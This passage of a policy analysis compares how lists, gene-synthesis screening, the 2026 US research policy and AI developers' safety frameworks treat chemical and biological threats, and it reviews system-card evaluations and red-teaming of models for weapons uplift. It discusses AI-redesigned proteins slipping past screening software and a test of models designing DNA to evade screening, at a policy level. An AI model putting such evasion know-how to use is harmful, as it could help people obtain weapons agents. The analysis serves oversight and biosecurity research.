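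Gene-synthesis screening therefore separates ricin from saxitoxin much as the molecular-type test does, although nobody designed it to settle the boundary between chemistry and biology. This division of labour is reasonable if the people responsible for chemical controls know that they must watch for saxitoxin, which may not be obvious from a list that files it under "pathogens and toxins".

A function-based rule is harder to apply to bioregulators. Genes encode many of them, but medical researchers routinely order those genes, and drug companies have used microbes carrying the human insulin gene for decades. Treating every potentially harmful hormone as a sequence of concern would stop many legitimate orders, but ignoring them all would miss any order meant to cause harm. Because the sequence alone doesn't distinguish the two, screeners have to rely mainly on checking the customer.

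### AI-redesigned proteins

Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, tested whether screening software would recognise harmful proteins after AI design tools had altered them. Their study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, was published in *Science* in October 2025. They started with 72 proteins of concern, including toxins and parts of viruses, and used the tools to generate more than 70,000 variants on a computer. They ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs.

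The programs recognised the natural proteins well but were much less reliable with the redesigned ones. Before publishing, the researchers told the relevant companies and officials and worked with software developers on an update. The updated programs detected about 97% of the variants that the researchers judged most likely to still work. The researchers also restricted access to the more sensitive data and asked an international biosecurity organisation to vet requests for it.

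The study showed that screening software meant to detect a protein's function inferred it from the sequence's resemblance to known sequences, although function depends largely on the protein's shape. The programs were therefore closer to a sophisticated list than the phrase "sequence of concern" implies. The update brought them somewhat closer to recognising function, before anyone had publicly reported an attack of this kind.

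The danger posed by the gap is less clear, because the researchers did not make the 70,000 proteins and relied on computer predictions to decide which ones were likely to work. Some of the missed variants were probably useless, and the 97% figure depends on the same uncertain predictions. The 2022 drug-discovery experiment had the same limitation, but the biological side had an advantage because gene-synthesis companies are an identifiable group whose software developers could install an update. There was no equivalent point for screening the small molecules that the drug-discovery software proposed.

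### The US research policy of 2026

On 28 July 2026, the White House released a policy, dated 20 July, on high-risk life sciences research. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, the health department said the policy focuses on the potential consequences of research instead of a limited list of pathogens.

In the policy, the United States Government (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more dangerous. The definition has two parts. First, the research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

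- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Second, the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". The examples include agricultural trade losses and an uncontrolled spread of disease that overwhelms hospitals. Some AI developers also define their thresholds partly by the scale of harm.

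The new policy replaced the 2024 US policy on dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens, along with earlier documents from 2012, 2014 and 2017. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, points out that most of the seven outcomes appeared in an American report in 2004. The 2012 policy listed seven very similar outcomes but applied them only to 15 named agents and toxins. The important change is that researchers must now consider the outcomes for any biological agent.

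The policy's definition of biological agents includes "biologically derived toxins" as well as microorganisms, infectious material and their components, but it does not define "biologically derived". Saxitoxin from shellfish clearly qualifies, but the status of a synthetic batch might be disputed. Guidance from the funding agencies, due by mid-November 2026, could settle the point.

The policy does not mention chemical agents or chemical research, so it would not cover work on a synthetic nerve agent or an aerosolised opioid unless that work also involved a biological agent. The ban also generally does not cover purely computational research, although the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

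Most of the seven outcomes make little sense for a poison. Saxitoxin, for example, has no host range and cannot be eradicated through vaccination. A project that made it more stable or harder to detect could meet the first part of the definition, but would also need to meet the second. A poison that does not spread from person to person seems less likely to overwhelm hospitals than a virus, so a saxitoxin project might well fall outside the definition where a comparable influenza project would not. A project that only measured saxitoxin in mussels would raise no issue.

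The principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, makes the first judgement and must attest to it in writing. If the research could produce one of the outcomes, a committee at the scientist's institution analyses the risks and benefits. The funding agency then sends any such proposal it is considering to a new independent review body, which should normally make a recommendation within 90 days. The body can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists said there was nothing to review.

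The policy requires this body to include expertise in fields ranging from microbiology and clinical medicine to cybersecurity and ethics, but it does not name toxicology or chemistry. The body can add other fields, so the omission need not be a serious obstacle, but it suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly about infection. A committee of microbiologists might have to judge whether a modified poison is more dangerous than the original.

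### How the three approaches compare

The table uses saxitoxin as the common example. The ratings for predictability are a rough judgement based on the rules described above.

| | Named list | Gene screening by function | Research policy based on consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone checks | The agent's identity and often its amount | Whether ordered DNA encodes something harmful | Whether research could make an agent more dangerous and cause serious harm to society |
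| Who checks | Laboratories, exporters and licensing officials | Gene-synthesis companies | Scientists, their institutions and funding agencies |
| Predictability | High | Medium | Low |
| New agents | After officials amend the list | Proteins that the software can recognise | Any biological agent or biologically derived toxin |
| Workload | Mostly limited to people who handle listed items | Software checks orders and staff examine matches | All life-sciences research at federally funded institutions |
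| Saxitoxin | Covered by name | Not covered directly | Covered if the research meets both parts of the definition |

Classifications based on lists are the easiest to predict. A laboratory manager can look up saxitoxin, weigh what is in the freezer and know whether to register. Consequences are much harder to assess in advance. The new US policy on high-risk life sciences research bans work that poses a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but work that could produce one but falls short of that threshold may continue after review. Two competent committees could easily place the same project on different sides of that line, although ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the health department's preparedness office, calls the policy a "single, clear standard". Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function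 Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law firm's guide, warns that institutions will need defensible procedures for making the distinction.

Some evidence suggests that this is a practical problem. In July 2025, the National Institutes of Health suspended funding for 40 experiments while applying an earlier definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. According to Reason (2025), even critics of such research objected that the suspensions included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. The new review body, which did not exist at the time, might prevent similar mistakes. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) still fears that the policy's broad definitions will shut down research needed to respond to outbreaks.

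The consequence-based approach also creates the most work. When the Bureau of Industry and Security added peptide synthesisers to its export list, it expected only about 40 extra licence applications a year. The research policy requires institutions with federal life-sciences funding to evaluate all their proposed and ongoing life-sciences research, including the large majority that nobody considers dangerous. Most of these evaluations will presumably be quick, but there will be many. Institutions must also train researchers every year and set up a review committee with at least five expert members.

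In return, the policy can cover an organism or toxin that officials don't yet know about. Wain-Hobson supports it for this reason, arguing that lists could never anticipate everything the life sciences might produce. He is probably right about lists, and neosaxitoxin and epibatidine are good examples. A sensible arrangement would use a list for well-known agents and reserve the slower judgement about consequences for unfamiliar ones. The United States already has something like this, because the new policy leaves the select agent rules and export controls in force.

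The policy widened its coverage by dropping the list of agents, but it still applies only to biology. If a federally funded laboratory proposes to make saxitoxin harder to detect, its scientists must consider the consequences and may have to go before the review body. If a chemist at the same institution proposes the same thing for a synthetic nerve agent, the policy does not apply, however similar the consequences might be. The chemist would still have to comply with chemical weapons law, but the funding form has no equivalent question about consequences.

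## Where AI developers' safety frameworks place chemical and biological threats

The 2026 US research policy applies its criteria about consequences only to biological research. Large AI developers' safety frameworks usually cover chemical threats too, under the same heading as biological ones. But many of the thresholds under that heading also depend on how much harm a model could make possible, and fewer chemical threats can reach a threshold set at a higher level of harm.

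### How a framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on the most severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies have followed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

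A developer first chooses which domains to monitor. Its analysts may start with a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and work out how a model might help cause it. They may also start with a model's capabilities and ask how people might misuse them.

The developer then writes one or more capability thresholds for each domain. These usually describe uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it. Staff test each new model to estimate whether it has reached a threshold.

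Finally, the developer sets safeguards for each threshold. It may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what customers ask for, or guard more closely against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds in each domain. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. "Critical" requires safeguards during development as well. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI had not specified which safeguards would be adequate at the Critical level, so it committed to halting further development at that level until it had.

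Measuring uplift also requires a baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, so it doesn't count help that people could already get from a search engine that year. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. These baselines are fairly similar, and both exclude help with much textbook chemistry.

### Which risks qualify

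The Frontier Model Forum gives four criteria for putting a risk in a framework:

- A frontier model adds to the risk and is not merely a substitute for existing tools.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale.
- There is a credible path to that harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible.

Chemical weapons meet three of these criteria fairly easily. A poison can act before anyone has time to respond, and terrorists have used nerve agents, so the path to harm is credible. The Forum's example of added risk is a model that lets low-skilled people build chemical weapons that previously only well-resourced states could build.

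The criterion for scale is harder to meet. The Forum says developers have no standard figure, but it suggests economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It also cites Britain's national risk register, under which an event is catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. That was one of the worst chemical attacks by a non-state group, but it fell far below both figures.

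However, the Forum describes an emerging consensus that treats CBRN threats as a single domain, so chemical weapons don't have to pass the test alone. Some threats in that domain could clearly cause harm on the necessary scale. The Forum's examples of the kinds of outcome that analysts study pair *known chemical* weapons with low- and moderately skilled people, and *novel biological* weapons with highly skilled people. These are only illustrations, but several developers' thresholds follow a similar pattern.

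OpenAI uses five criteria, which it says were partly inspired by Meta's framework. Four broadly match the Forum's, and the fifth is that OpenAI can measure the relevant capability. OpenAI can therefore exclude a domain from close tracking because it is hard to test, even if it is very dangerous.

### Current labels and thresholds

OpenAI now has two frameworks. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of a document formerly called the Frontier AI Framework.

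The table summarises the thresholds of four large developers. Meta and Anthropic both label theirs CB, for chemical and biological, but number them differently, so Anthropic's CB-2 is closest to Meta's CB 3.

| Framework | Label | Thresholds | Harm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical | High: helps novices create known biological or chemical threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
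| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | CBRN | Tiers 2 and 3 repeat High and Critical almost word for word | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Anthropic, thresholds of early 2026 | Chemical and biological | CB-1: non-novel weapons. CB-2: novel weapons | For CB-2, damage far beyond COVID-19 |
| Google, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | CBRN | Gives uplift to people or groups with low to medium resources | Critical level: "severe scale". Tracked level: "significant but not severe" |
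| Meta, version 2 | Chemical and biological | CB 1: known biological or chemical weapons, for people with low or moderate skill. CB 2: biological or chemical weapons equivalent to known agents, for highly skilled people. CB 3: biological weapons with novel capabilities, for highly skilled people | CB 1: medium impact. CB 2 and CB 3: high impact |

OpenAI's two documents use almost the same thresholds, but the amount of property damage that counts as severe differs between them by a factor of hundreds. OpenAI acknowledges that the documents may define catastrophic risk differently, because one follows the law and the other sets out the company's own approach.

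OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI still judged the model against the existing framework in *Path to Astra*. Cybersecurity prompted the rewrite, so the biological and chemical thresholds may not change much, but OpenAI could revise its definition of severe harm for every domain.

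The wording also leaves a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, points out that the High threshold leaves unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Meta's "medium-impact" is similarly vague, since one reader might take it to mean dozens of deaths and another thousands. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that companies have written their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, which makes them hard for outsiders to compare or audit.

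### How the labels changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* put all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in a single category. In April 2025, OpenAI kept biological and chemical threats as a tracked category and moved nuclear and radiological ones to a list of subjects for further research. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked categories as areas with mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards.

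OpenAI separated nuclear threats from chemical and biological ones mainly because it could not fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Much of the necessary knowledge is secret, and a builder also needs fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI did not suggest that nuclear weapons were less dangerous than chemical ones. It kept chemical and biological threats together because neither presented the same obstacle to testing, and it did not claim that the two were closely connected scientifically.

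By early 2026, Anthropic had similarly moved from thresholds for CBRN weapons as a group to two thresholds covering only chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for non-novel weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Because these thresholds separate weapons by novelty, each includes both domains in principle. A familiar nerve agent and a familiar pathogen would both come under CB-1.

Google has kept the CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) label. OpenAI returned to it in May 2026 for its governance framework, where it says it builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats and is still researching radiological and nuclear ones. OpenAI therefore uses a broad label for regulators and a narrower one for its own policy, with nearly identical thresholds under both, so the label alone is poor evidence of what a company's staff work on.

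The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies show they comply with the EU AI Act, probably encouraged the return to CBRN. The code treats CBRN threats as one of four kinds of systemic risk, alongside cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The same four categories appear in OpenAI's governance framework and in a model framework for developers by METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities (METR, 2025). METR later also drew on SB 53 for its model framework.

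Under the EU grouping, a company that signs the code can't ignore nuclear threats just because they are hard to test. But grouping four types of threat also makes it easier for a company to discuss them all while testing mainly for one. OpenAI openly does something similar. In both frameworks, it prioritizes biological evaluations because biological threats could be more severe. The Preparedness Framework adds that the results will serve as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category.

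### How a harm level narrows a joint label

Anthropic's early 2026 wording of CB-2 is the clearest example of a required level of harm narrowing what a label covers. The threshold covered novel chemical and biological weapons, but only those that could do far more damage than COVID-19, which has killed about seven million people by official counts. By comparison, gas killed about 90,000 people in all of the First World War, by the usual estimate, even though several industrial powers were making and firing it.

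Unlike a contagious pathogen, a poison harms only the people it reaches, so it is very hard to imagine a chemical weapon or toxin causing more damage than COVID-19. A new contagious virus conceivably could.

In that wording, CB-2 seems to have been in practice a threshold for contagious biological agents, because a non-contagious agent could qualify only under quite extreme assumptions, such as repeated use on several continents. Anthropic did not draw this conclusion, and the threshold's name still included chemical weapons. If Anthropic drops the comparison with COVID-19 from a later wording, the inference no longer holds.

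The early 2026 wording also seems to leave a gap between the thresholds. Suppose a model helped someone design a new nerve agent that could kill 2,000 people. Because the agent is new, it would not obviously belong under CB-1, but it would do far less damage than CB-2 required. Anthropic might well treat it as CB-1 anyway, since a person who can make a new agent can presumably make a known one. A developer could avoid the problem by basing one threshold on novelty and another on scale.

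Meta's earlier framework named chemical weapons only in CB 1, the tier for known, medium-impact weapons, so it treated only biological weapons as high-impact. The current version adds chemical weapons to CB 2. CB 3, the top tier, still covers only biological weapons, and its scenario describes a well-resourced group developing a novel biological agent. A model that helped experts invent a new nerve agent would therefore have no obvious place in CB 3, though it might fit CB 2 if the agent was about as harmful as existing ones. The 2022 drug-discovery experiment, in which software proposed thousands of possible poisons, is a reason to take that case seriously.

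A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in two ways. One is helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel "threat vector", a phrase broad enough to include a chemical. The other is completing the production cycle of a "regulated or novel biological threat", which leaves out synthetic chemicals. This second phrase might include saxitoxin, which US select agent rules regulate with pathogens, but OpenAI doesn't say which regulations it means. The associated risk is millions of deaths, and the recommended response includes pandemic preparedness, which suggests that OpenAI was thinking mainly of an epidemic.

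OpenAI's example of a sufficiently dangerous agent makes the boundary less clear. OpenAI compares the novel threat to a "Class A" agent on the list of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and describes such agents as having high mortality and ease of transmission. But that class also includes botulinum toxin and the anthrax bacterium, which do not spread easily between people. A novel toxin as dangerous as botulinum toxin might therefore fit OpenAI's example without having the ease of transmission in its description.

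Harm levels also affect the lower thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold refers only to "known biological or chemical threats" and sets no minimum number of deaths, but OpenAI's general definition of severe harm requires thousands of people dead or gravely injured. Iraq's 1988 chemical attack on Halabja, which killed up to 5,000 people by most estimates, would meet that definition, but an air force carried it out. A novice with a small amount of poison is much less likely to cause harm on that scale. It is unclear whether OpenAI would apply the definition to each possible attack or use it only to decide which categories deserve attention. The second reading fits the document's structure somewhat better, and under it a model could reach High by helping with fairly small chemical attacks.

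### Severity and frequency

Which threats Google's threshold excludes is harder to predict because it refers to "additional expected harm". Expected harm combines an event's severity with its likelihood, so in principle many small attacks could count as much as one enormous one.

Anterola and colleagues set out a simple way to calculate it. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempts in a year (*N*) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and by the harm from each success (*h*):

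expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

They calculate this figure with AI assistance, subtract the figure without it, and add up the differences across all the routes.

Some invented numbers show how this affects the two domains. Suppose AI increases attempts to use a known toxin from 2 a year to 10 and raises the chance of success from 5% to 20%, and each success kills 60 people. Expected deaths rise from 6 a year to 120, an increase of 114. Now suppose one group a year tries to release a new contagious pathogen, AI raises its chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and a success would kill 10 million people. Expected deaths rise from 100 a year to 1,000, an increase of 900.

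The pathogen contributes more expected deaths in this example, even though each attempt to use it is 2,000 times less likely to succeed. But if AI increased the toxin attempts to 100 a year, the toxin would add 1,194 expected deaths and overtake the pathogen. That would be far more attempts than have been seen historically, so ranking threats by expected harm usually still means concentrating on contagious agents, though it doesn't exclude other agents by definition.

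Nobody has good values to put into the formula. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence on biological risk was too thin to support a numerical threshold, although they produced an illustrative one for cyberattacks. They also say that the main companies track three categories: cyber, biological and automated AI research. That description omits chemical threats, though OpenAI and Google both include them in their labels.

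Google has a second level that should cover more chemical threats. Version 3.1 of its framework introduced "tracked" levels for risks below its critical ones, and the CBRN level covers attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Google scales its safeguards process to the risk. It assesses the remaining risk before release at either level, but requires a formal safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, only at the critical level. This is a sensible way to include smaller threats without treating them all as critical.

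### Sixty deaths and the different thresholds

Two imaginary cases show how much the choice of threshold matters. In the first, a novice with a model's help uses a known, non-contagious toxin and kills 60 people. Nobody else is seriously injured, and there is little property damage. In the second, a team of experts uses a model to develop a novel contagious pathogen, which kills tens of millions.

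Anterola and colleagues summarise the catastrophic risks covered by SB 53 as risks of materially contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. They report that New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. Company thresholds describe what a model can do before anyone has been hurt, so the table gives the most likely result for a model capable of providing the help in each case. Except for the comparison with SB 53's figure, these results are inferences from the wording, not the developers' own rulings.

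| Test | Known toxin, 60 deaths | Novel contagious pathogen, tens of millions of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Tier 2, and over its figure of 50 deaths | Tier 3 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High on the wording of the threshold, but far below its definition of severe harm | Critical |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | CB-1 at most | CB-2 |
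| Google | Probably the tracked level | Critical level, if the team has low to medium resources |
| Meta | CB 1, if 60 deaths is "medium-impact" | CB 3 |

Under SB 53's definition, the 60 deaths in the toxin case count as catastrophic whether ricin is classed as chemical or biological. It is less clear whether most of the companies' own thresholds cover the case. SB 53 requires developers to explain publicly how they assess and manage such risks, but they still write their own capability thresholds, and the law does not require them to stop a release whenever a model might contribute to more than 50 deaths.

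The frameworks treat the pathogen much more consistently, except that they differ on the attacker's resources. Google's threshold refers to people or groups with low to medium resources, while Meta's scenario for CB 3 describes a group with extensive resources. A very well-funded team could therefore fit Meta's threshold but fall outside the wording of Google's. Google presumably chose its wording because such a team needs less help from a model, but the two companies may test for different things even when they agree about the danger.

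If the toxin case instead caused 40 deaths and 20 serious injuries, it would still exceed the figure in SB 53, which counts both, but not the figure of 50 in OpenAI's governance framework, which mentions only deaths. OpenAI gives that figure as one example of severe harm, so it could still include the case. If two separate attacks killed 30 people each, neither would reach OpenAI's figure for a single incident, but Google's measure of expected harm could count them together.

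### One domain or two

One argument for a joint domain is that the same people might misuse a model to pursue either kind of weapon. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria in Tokyo in 1993, without known casualties, and later released sarin in the subway. A group like that chooses whatever seems most likely to work. If a developer blocked only questions about pathogens, the group might ask about poisons instead.

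Chemical and biological threats also require some of the same skills. Meta's list of abilities that could make a model dangerous at CB 1 includes graduate-level knowledge of biology, biochemistry and chemistry, as well as summarising technical material for non-experts. A model that explains laboratory problems clearly to a beginner in one subject can probably do so in the other.

Many safeguards also apply to both chemical and biological threats. Refusals, monitoring and account bans work in much the same way whatever substance a user asks about, and preventing theft of a model's weights keeps thieves from getting any of its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI attaches one set of safeguards to its High threshold for both domains. With a joint domain, staff also do not have to classify ricin or a modified peptide as chemical or biological before deciding who is responsible for it, which avoids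 the kind of gap that Robinson saw between the two weapons treaties.

The strongest reason to separate chemical from biological threats is the difference in the scale of harm. A single threshold set for pandemics will exclude most chemical attacks. If the threshold is lowered to cover those attacks, the developer may apply its strictest safeguards to a great deal of ordinary chemistry, which would annoy many legitimate users and do little to reduce the worst risks.

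Scale also affects how much a developer can learn from its mistakes. The forum post on OpenAI's framework argues that chemical and biological misuse is a relatively low-stakes problem for a model hosted on a company's own servers, because small-scale misuse would probably be discovered first and the company could then withdraw the model. This is fairly plausible for poisons, although some people would be harmed before the company acted. It is much less reassuring for a contagious pathogen, because the first successful release might cause a catastrophe.

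The bottlenecks also differ. For chemical weapons, they include the ingredients, equipment and practical skill that the OPCW's working group on AI described. Someone working with a pathogen has to obtain the organism, or the DNA to build it, and keep it alive. Once it spreads, victims produce more of it, so the attacker may not need to make large quantities. A model could therefore remove an important obstacle in one domain without affecting the main ones in the other. Developers also need different specialists to recognise when this happens, because a virologist may not know which part of a chemical process is difficult.

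The main weakness of using biological tests as indicators for a joint chemical and biological category is that a model unusually good at chemistry could in principle score below the danger level on those tests and still give a novice real help with a poison. The approach works if a model's biological and chemical abilities rise together, or if the biological ones always reach a dangerous level first. OpenAI justifies it by saying that biological threats are potentially more severe. That is a good reason to test biology first, but it isn't evidence that a biological score predicts chemical ability.

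A developer could combine joint and separate treatment, because the arguments for a joint domain are mostly about safeguards and the arguments for separate domains are mostly about thresholds and tests. It could keep both threats under one heading with the same basic safeguards, but give chemical threats a lower harm threshold and their own evaluations. Google's tracked level and Meta's medium-impact tier already do part of this. The extra tests would take money and expert time, and a company might reasonably spend less on them than on biological tests. It would at least have to disclose that choice, which is easy to avoid under a joint label.

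## What developers' chemical and biological evaluations test

A developer that groups chemical and biological threats under one label still has to decide which to test for. The best public record of those decisions is the system card, a document many developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards.

A test's label can cover more threats than the test measures. For example, a developer might list a virology exam under the heading "chemical and biological", even though the exam doesn't cover sarin, a nerve agent. This isn't dishonest if the developer describes the exam clearly, but someone who reads only the heading and the conclusion could easily believe that specialists had tested the model on nerve agents.

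### Three kinds of test

In an automated test, the model answers questions or works through a problem on a computer, and software grades the result. Staff can repeat the test on every version of a model and compare the scores. The main weakness is that a good score doesn't show that anyone could do the work in a laboratory.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how useful the help was. They can follow up on anything that worries them, so they may find problems that no exam would reveal. But their ratings are subjective, and often only a few specialists take part.

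An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. It measures uplift directly, while exams and red-teaming give only indirect evidence of it. But uplift trials are slow and expensive, and a trial with few participants gives a very uncertain result.

Developers often run these tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. Otherwise a low score might mean only that the model declined to answer.

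### The five tests of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, describes five automated evaluations, all biological, under the company's joint chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

| Test | Threshold | What the model does | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology tasks | CB-1 | Plans the stages of obtaining a virus, in two long exercises | Above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
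| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | CB-1 | Answers virology questions that include images | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.59 |
| DNA synthesis screening evasion | CB-1 | Designs DNA that screening software might miss | For low concern, success with all 10 target pathogens on at least one screening method | 7 of 10 |
| RNA sequence design | CB-2 | Predicts how unfamiliar RNA sequences will perform and designs better ones | 75th percentile of 57 human participants, then the best participant | Beat the first benchmark |
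| Viral shell prediction | CB-2 | Predicts whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | A simple use of a specialised protein model | Beat the benchmark |

The virology tasks and the VCT both come partly from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Specialists average only about 22% on the VCT, and Opus 5 scored more than twice that.

For the RNA test, Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company that has given the same problem to human participants since 2018. Participants and models receive RNA sequences with scores from an experiment, but are not told what the experiment measured. They have to find the pattern and propose new sequences that should score well. The shell test uses adeno-associated viruses, which are common in gene therapy. Anthropic describes both tests as necessary but insufficient early indicators, so passing them does not mean that a model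 can design a weapon.

The DNA test is the least reliable of the five. Opus 5 succeeded with seven pathogens, while Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the stronger model, succeeded with two. Anthropic says in its later card for Mythos 5.1 that it intends to retire the test because it increasingly doubts that the scores reflect whether the DNA would work.

None of the five is directly about a toxin, though Anthropic says the skill behind the RNA test could contribute to designing new toxins as well as to enhancing pathogens. That is plausible for protein toxins such as ricin but much less so for saxitoxin, and it doesn't apply to sarin.

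### Why Opus 5 had no chemical test

Anthropic states in the card that it did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming for Opus 5. It says it ran only automated assessments, and left out expert red-teaming, uplift trials and all other tests that needed human participants, because Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5, the company's most capable model in this area.

This decision removed the human part of both the biological and the chemical testing. Anthropic had five automated tests for biology but none for chemistry, so no chemical testing remained.

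The reason makes sense if Opus 5 is the weaker model. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic judged it weaker based partly on a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design project and produce 30 designs for proteins that attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a closely related one. Mythos 5 produced all 30. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 on its first attempt and none on its second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

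Anthropic exempted Opus 5 from chemical testing based on a comparison of only three runs, all of them biological. The inference is reasonable, because a habit of endless self-checking would probably hamper a model in chemistry too. But the chemical and biological risk assessment leaves out some relevant evidence, an organic chemistry test that the same card lists among the model's ordinary scientific abilities.

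The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 looked slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology, and questioned why the public version of Mythos 5 needed stricter biology safeguards if Opus 5 did not.

For chemical threats, Anthropic relied on safeguards. It says it monitors for chemical risks and blocks "high-priority non-dual-use chemical weapons content" with classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations.

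### Chemical red-teaming of the Mythos models

Anthropic has tested other models on chemistry, including Mythos Preview, which it described in April 2026. Two experts in defence against chemical weapons red-teamed that model, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of its system card. They found the model useful for speeding up work but not capable of novel insights, much as the biologists did.

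Mythos 5 received the fullest chemical testing, in June. Anthropic offers it to a restricted group of users and releases it to the public with extra safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic reports that expert chemical red-teamers rated its help at or near specialist level, and higher than the median rating from the biologists. They found it particularly good at weighing up candidate agents and following standard procedures.

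Anthropic also ran an uplift trial on novel chemical agents. Ten chemists with doctorates worked independently, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic elsewhere calls this a non-expert exercise, presumably because the chemists had no background in weapons. Outside experts graded the results. The trial found moderate uplift overall and a significant advantage over the internet-only group. The plans looked plausible on paper but ran into physical problems and difficulties of scale that the model could not resolve.

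This very small trial is the nearest thing to a controlled chemical trial in Anthropic's 2026 cards. The comparison group had three people, so one unusually good or bad chemist accounts for a third of the group's result. Nobody made anything, so the trial measured the quality of plans. Anthropic's summary table of its Mythos 5 tests leaves out this trial but includes the equivalent biological one, which had five teams of three people.

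The biological testing of Mythos 5 was also more varied. In one exercise, six biologists each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists outperformed all three teams with specialist biologists. Anthropic regarded this as its strongest single piece of evidence that the model was close to CB-2. It had no chemical exercise that compared generalists with specialists, so it could not have found similar evidence about chemistry.

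That gap matters more now that the threshold has changed. In early 2026, CB-2 required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, which in practice excluded nearly every poison. By June, Anthropic defined CB-2 by whether a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon with the potential for catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among its changes since the February report. A new nerve agent fits the June wording more easily, although someone would still have to judge whether it was catastrophic enough.

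Anthropic asked experts to rate the uplift from Mythos 5.1, the September successor model, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist (a 3). A third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. The biologists' median rating was 2.

Three such ratings can support almost any conclusion about whether the model is better at chemistry or biology. The chemists' median would be 3, which is above the biologists', but their mean would be 2. The expert who gave a 0 might have asked harder questions, used the model badly, or been the only one to notice that its answers were wrong.

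An outside review of the Mythos 5.1 card agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2. But it counted only three chemical weapons experts and objected to relying so heavily on the subjective judgements of so few people. It also called for independent assessors to check the company's conclusions. Such outside checks are possible, since SecureBio has reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. However, SecureBio also helped create three of the five tests in the Opus 5 card, and it specialises in biology, so a review of the chemical side would also need another assessor. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5 before release, but the tests that Anthropic reports from it concern cyberattacks and the model's general behaviour.

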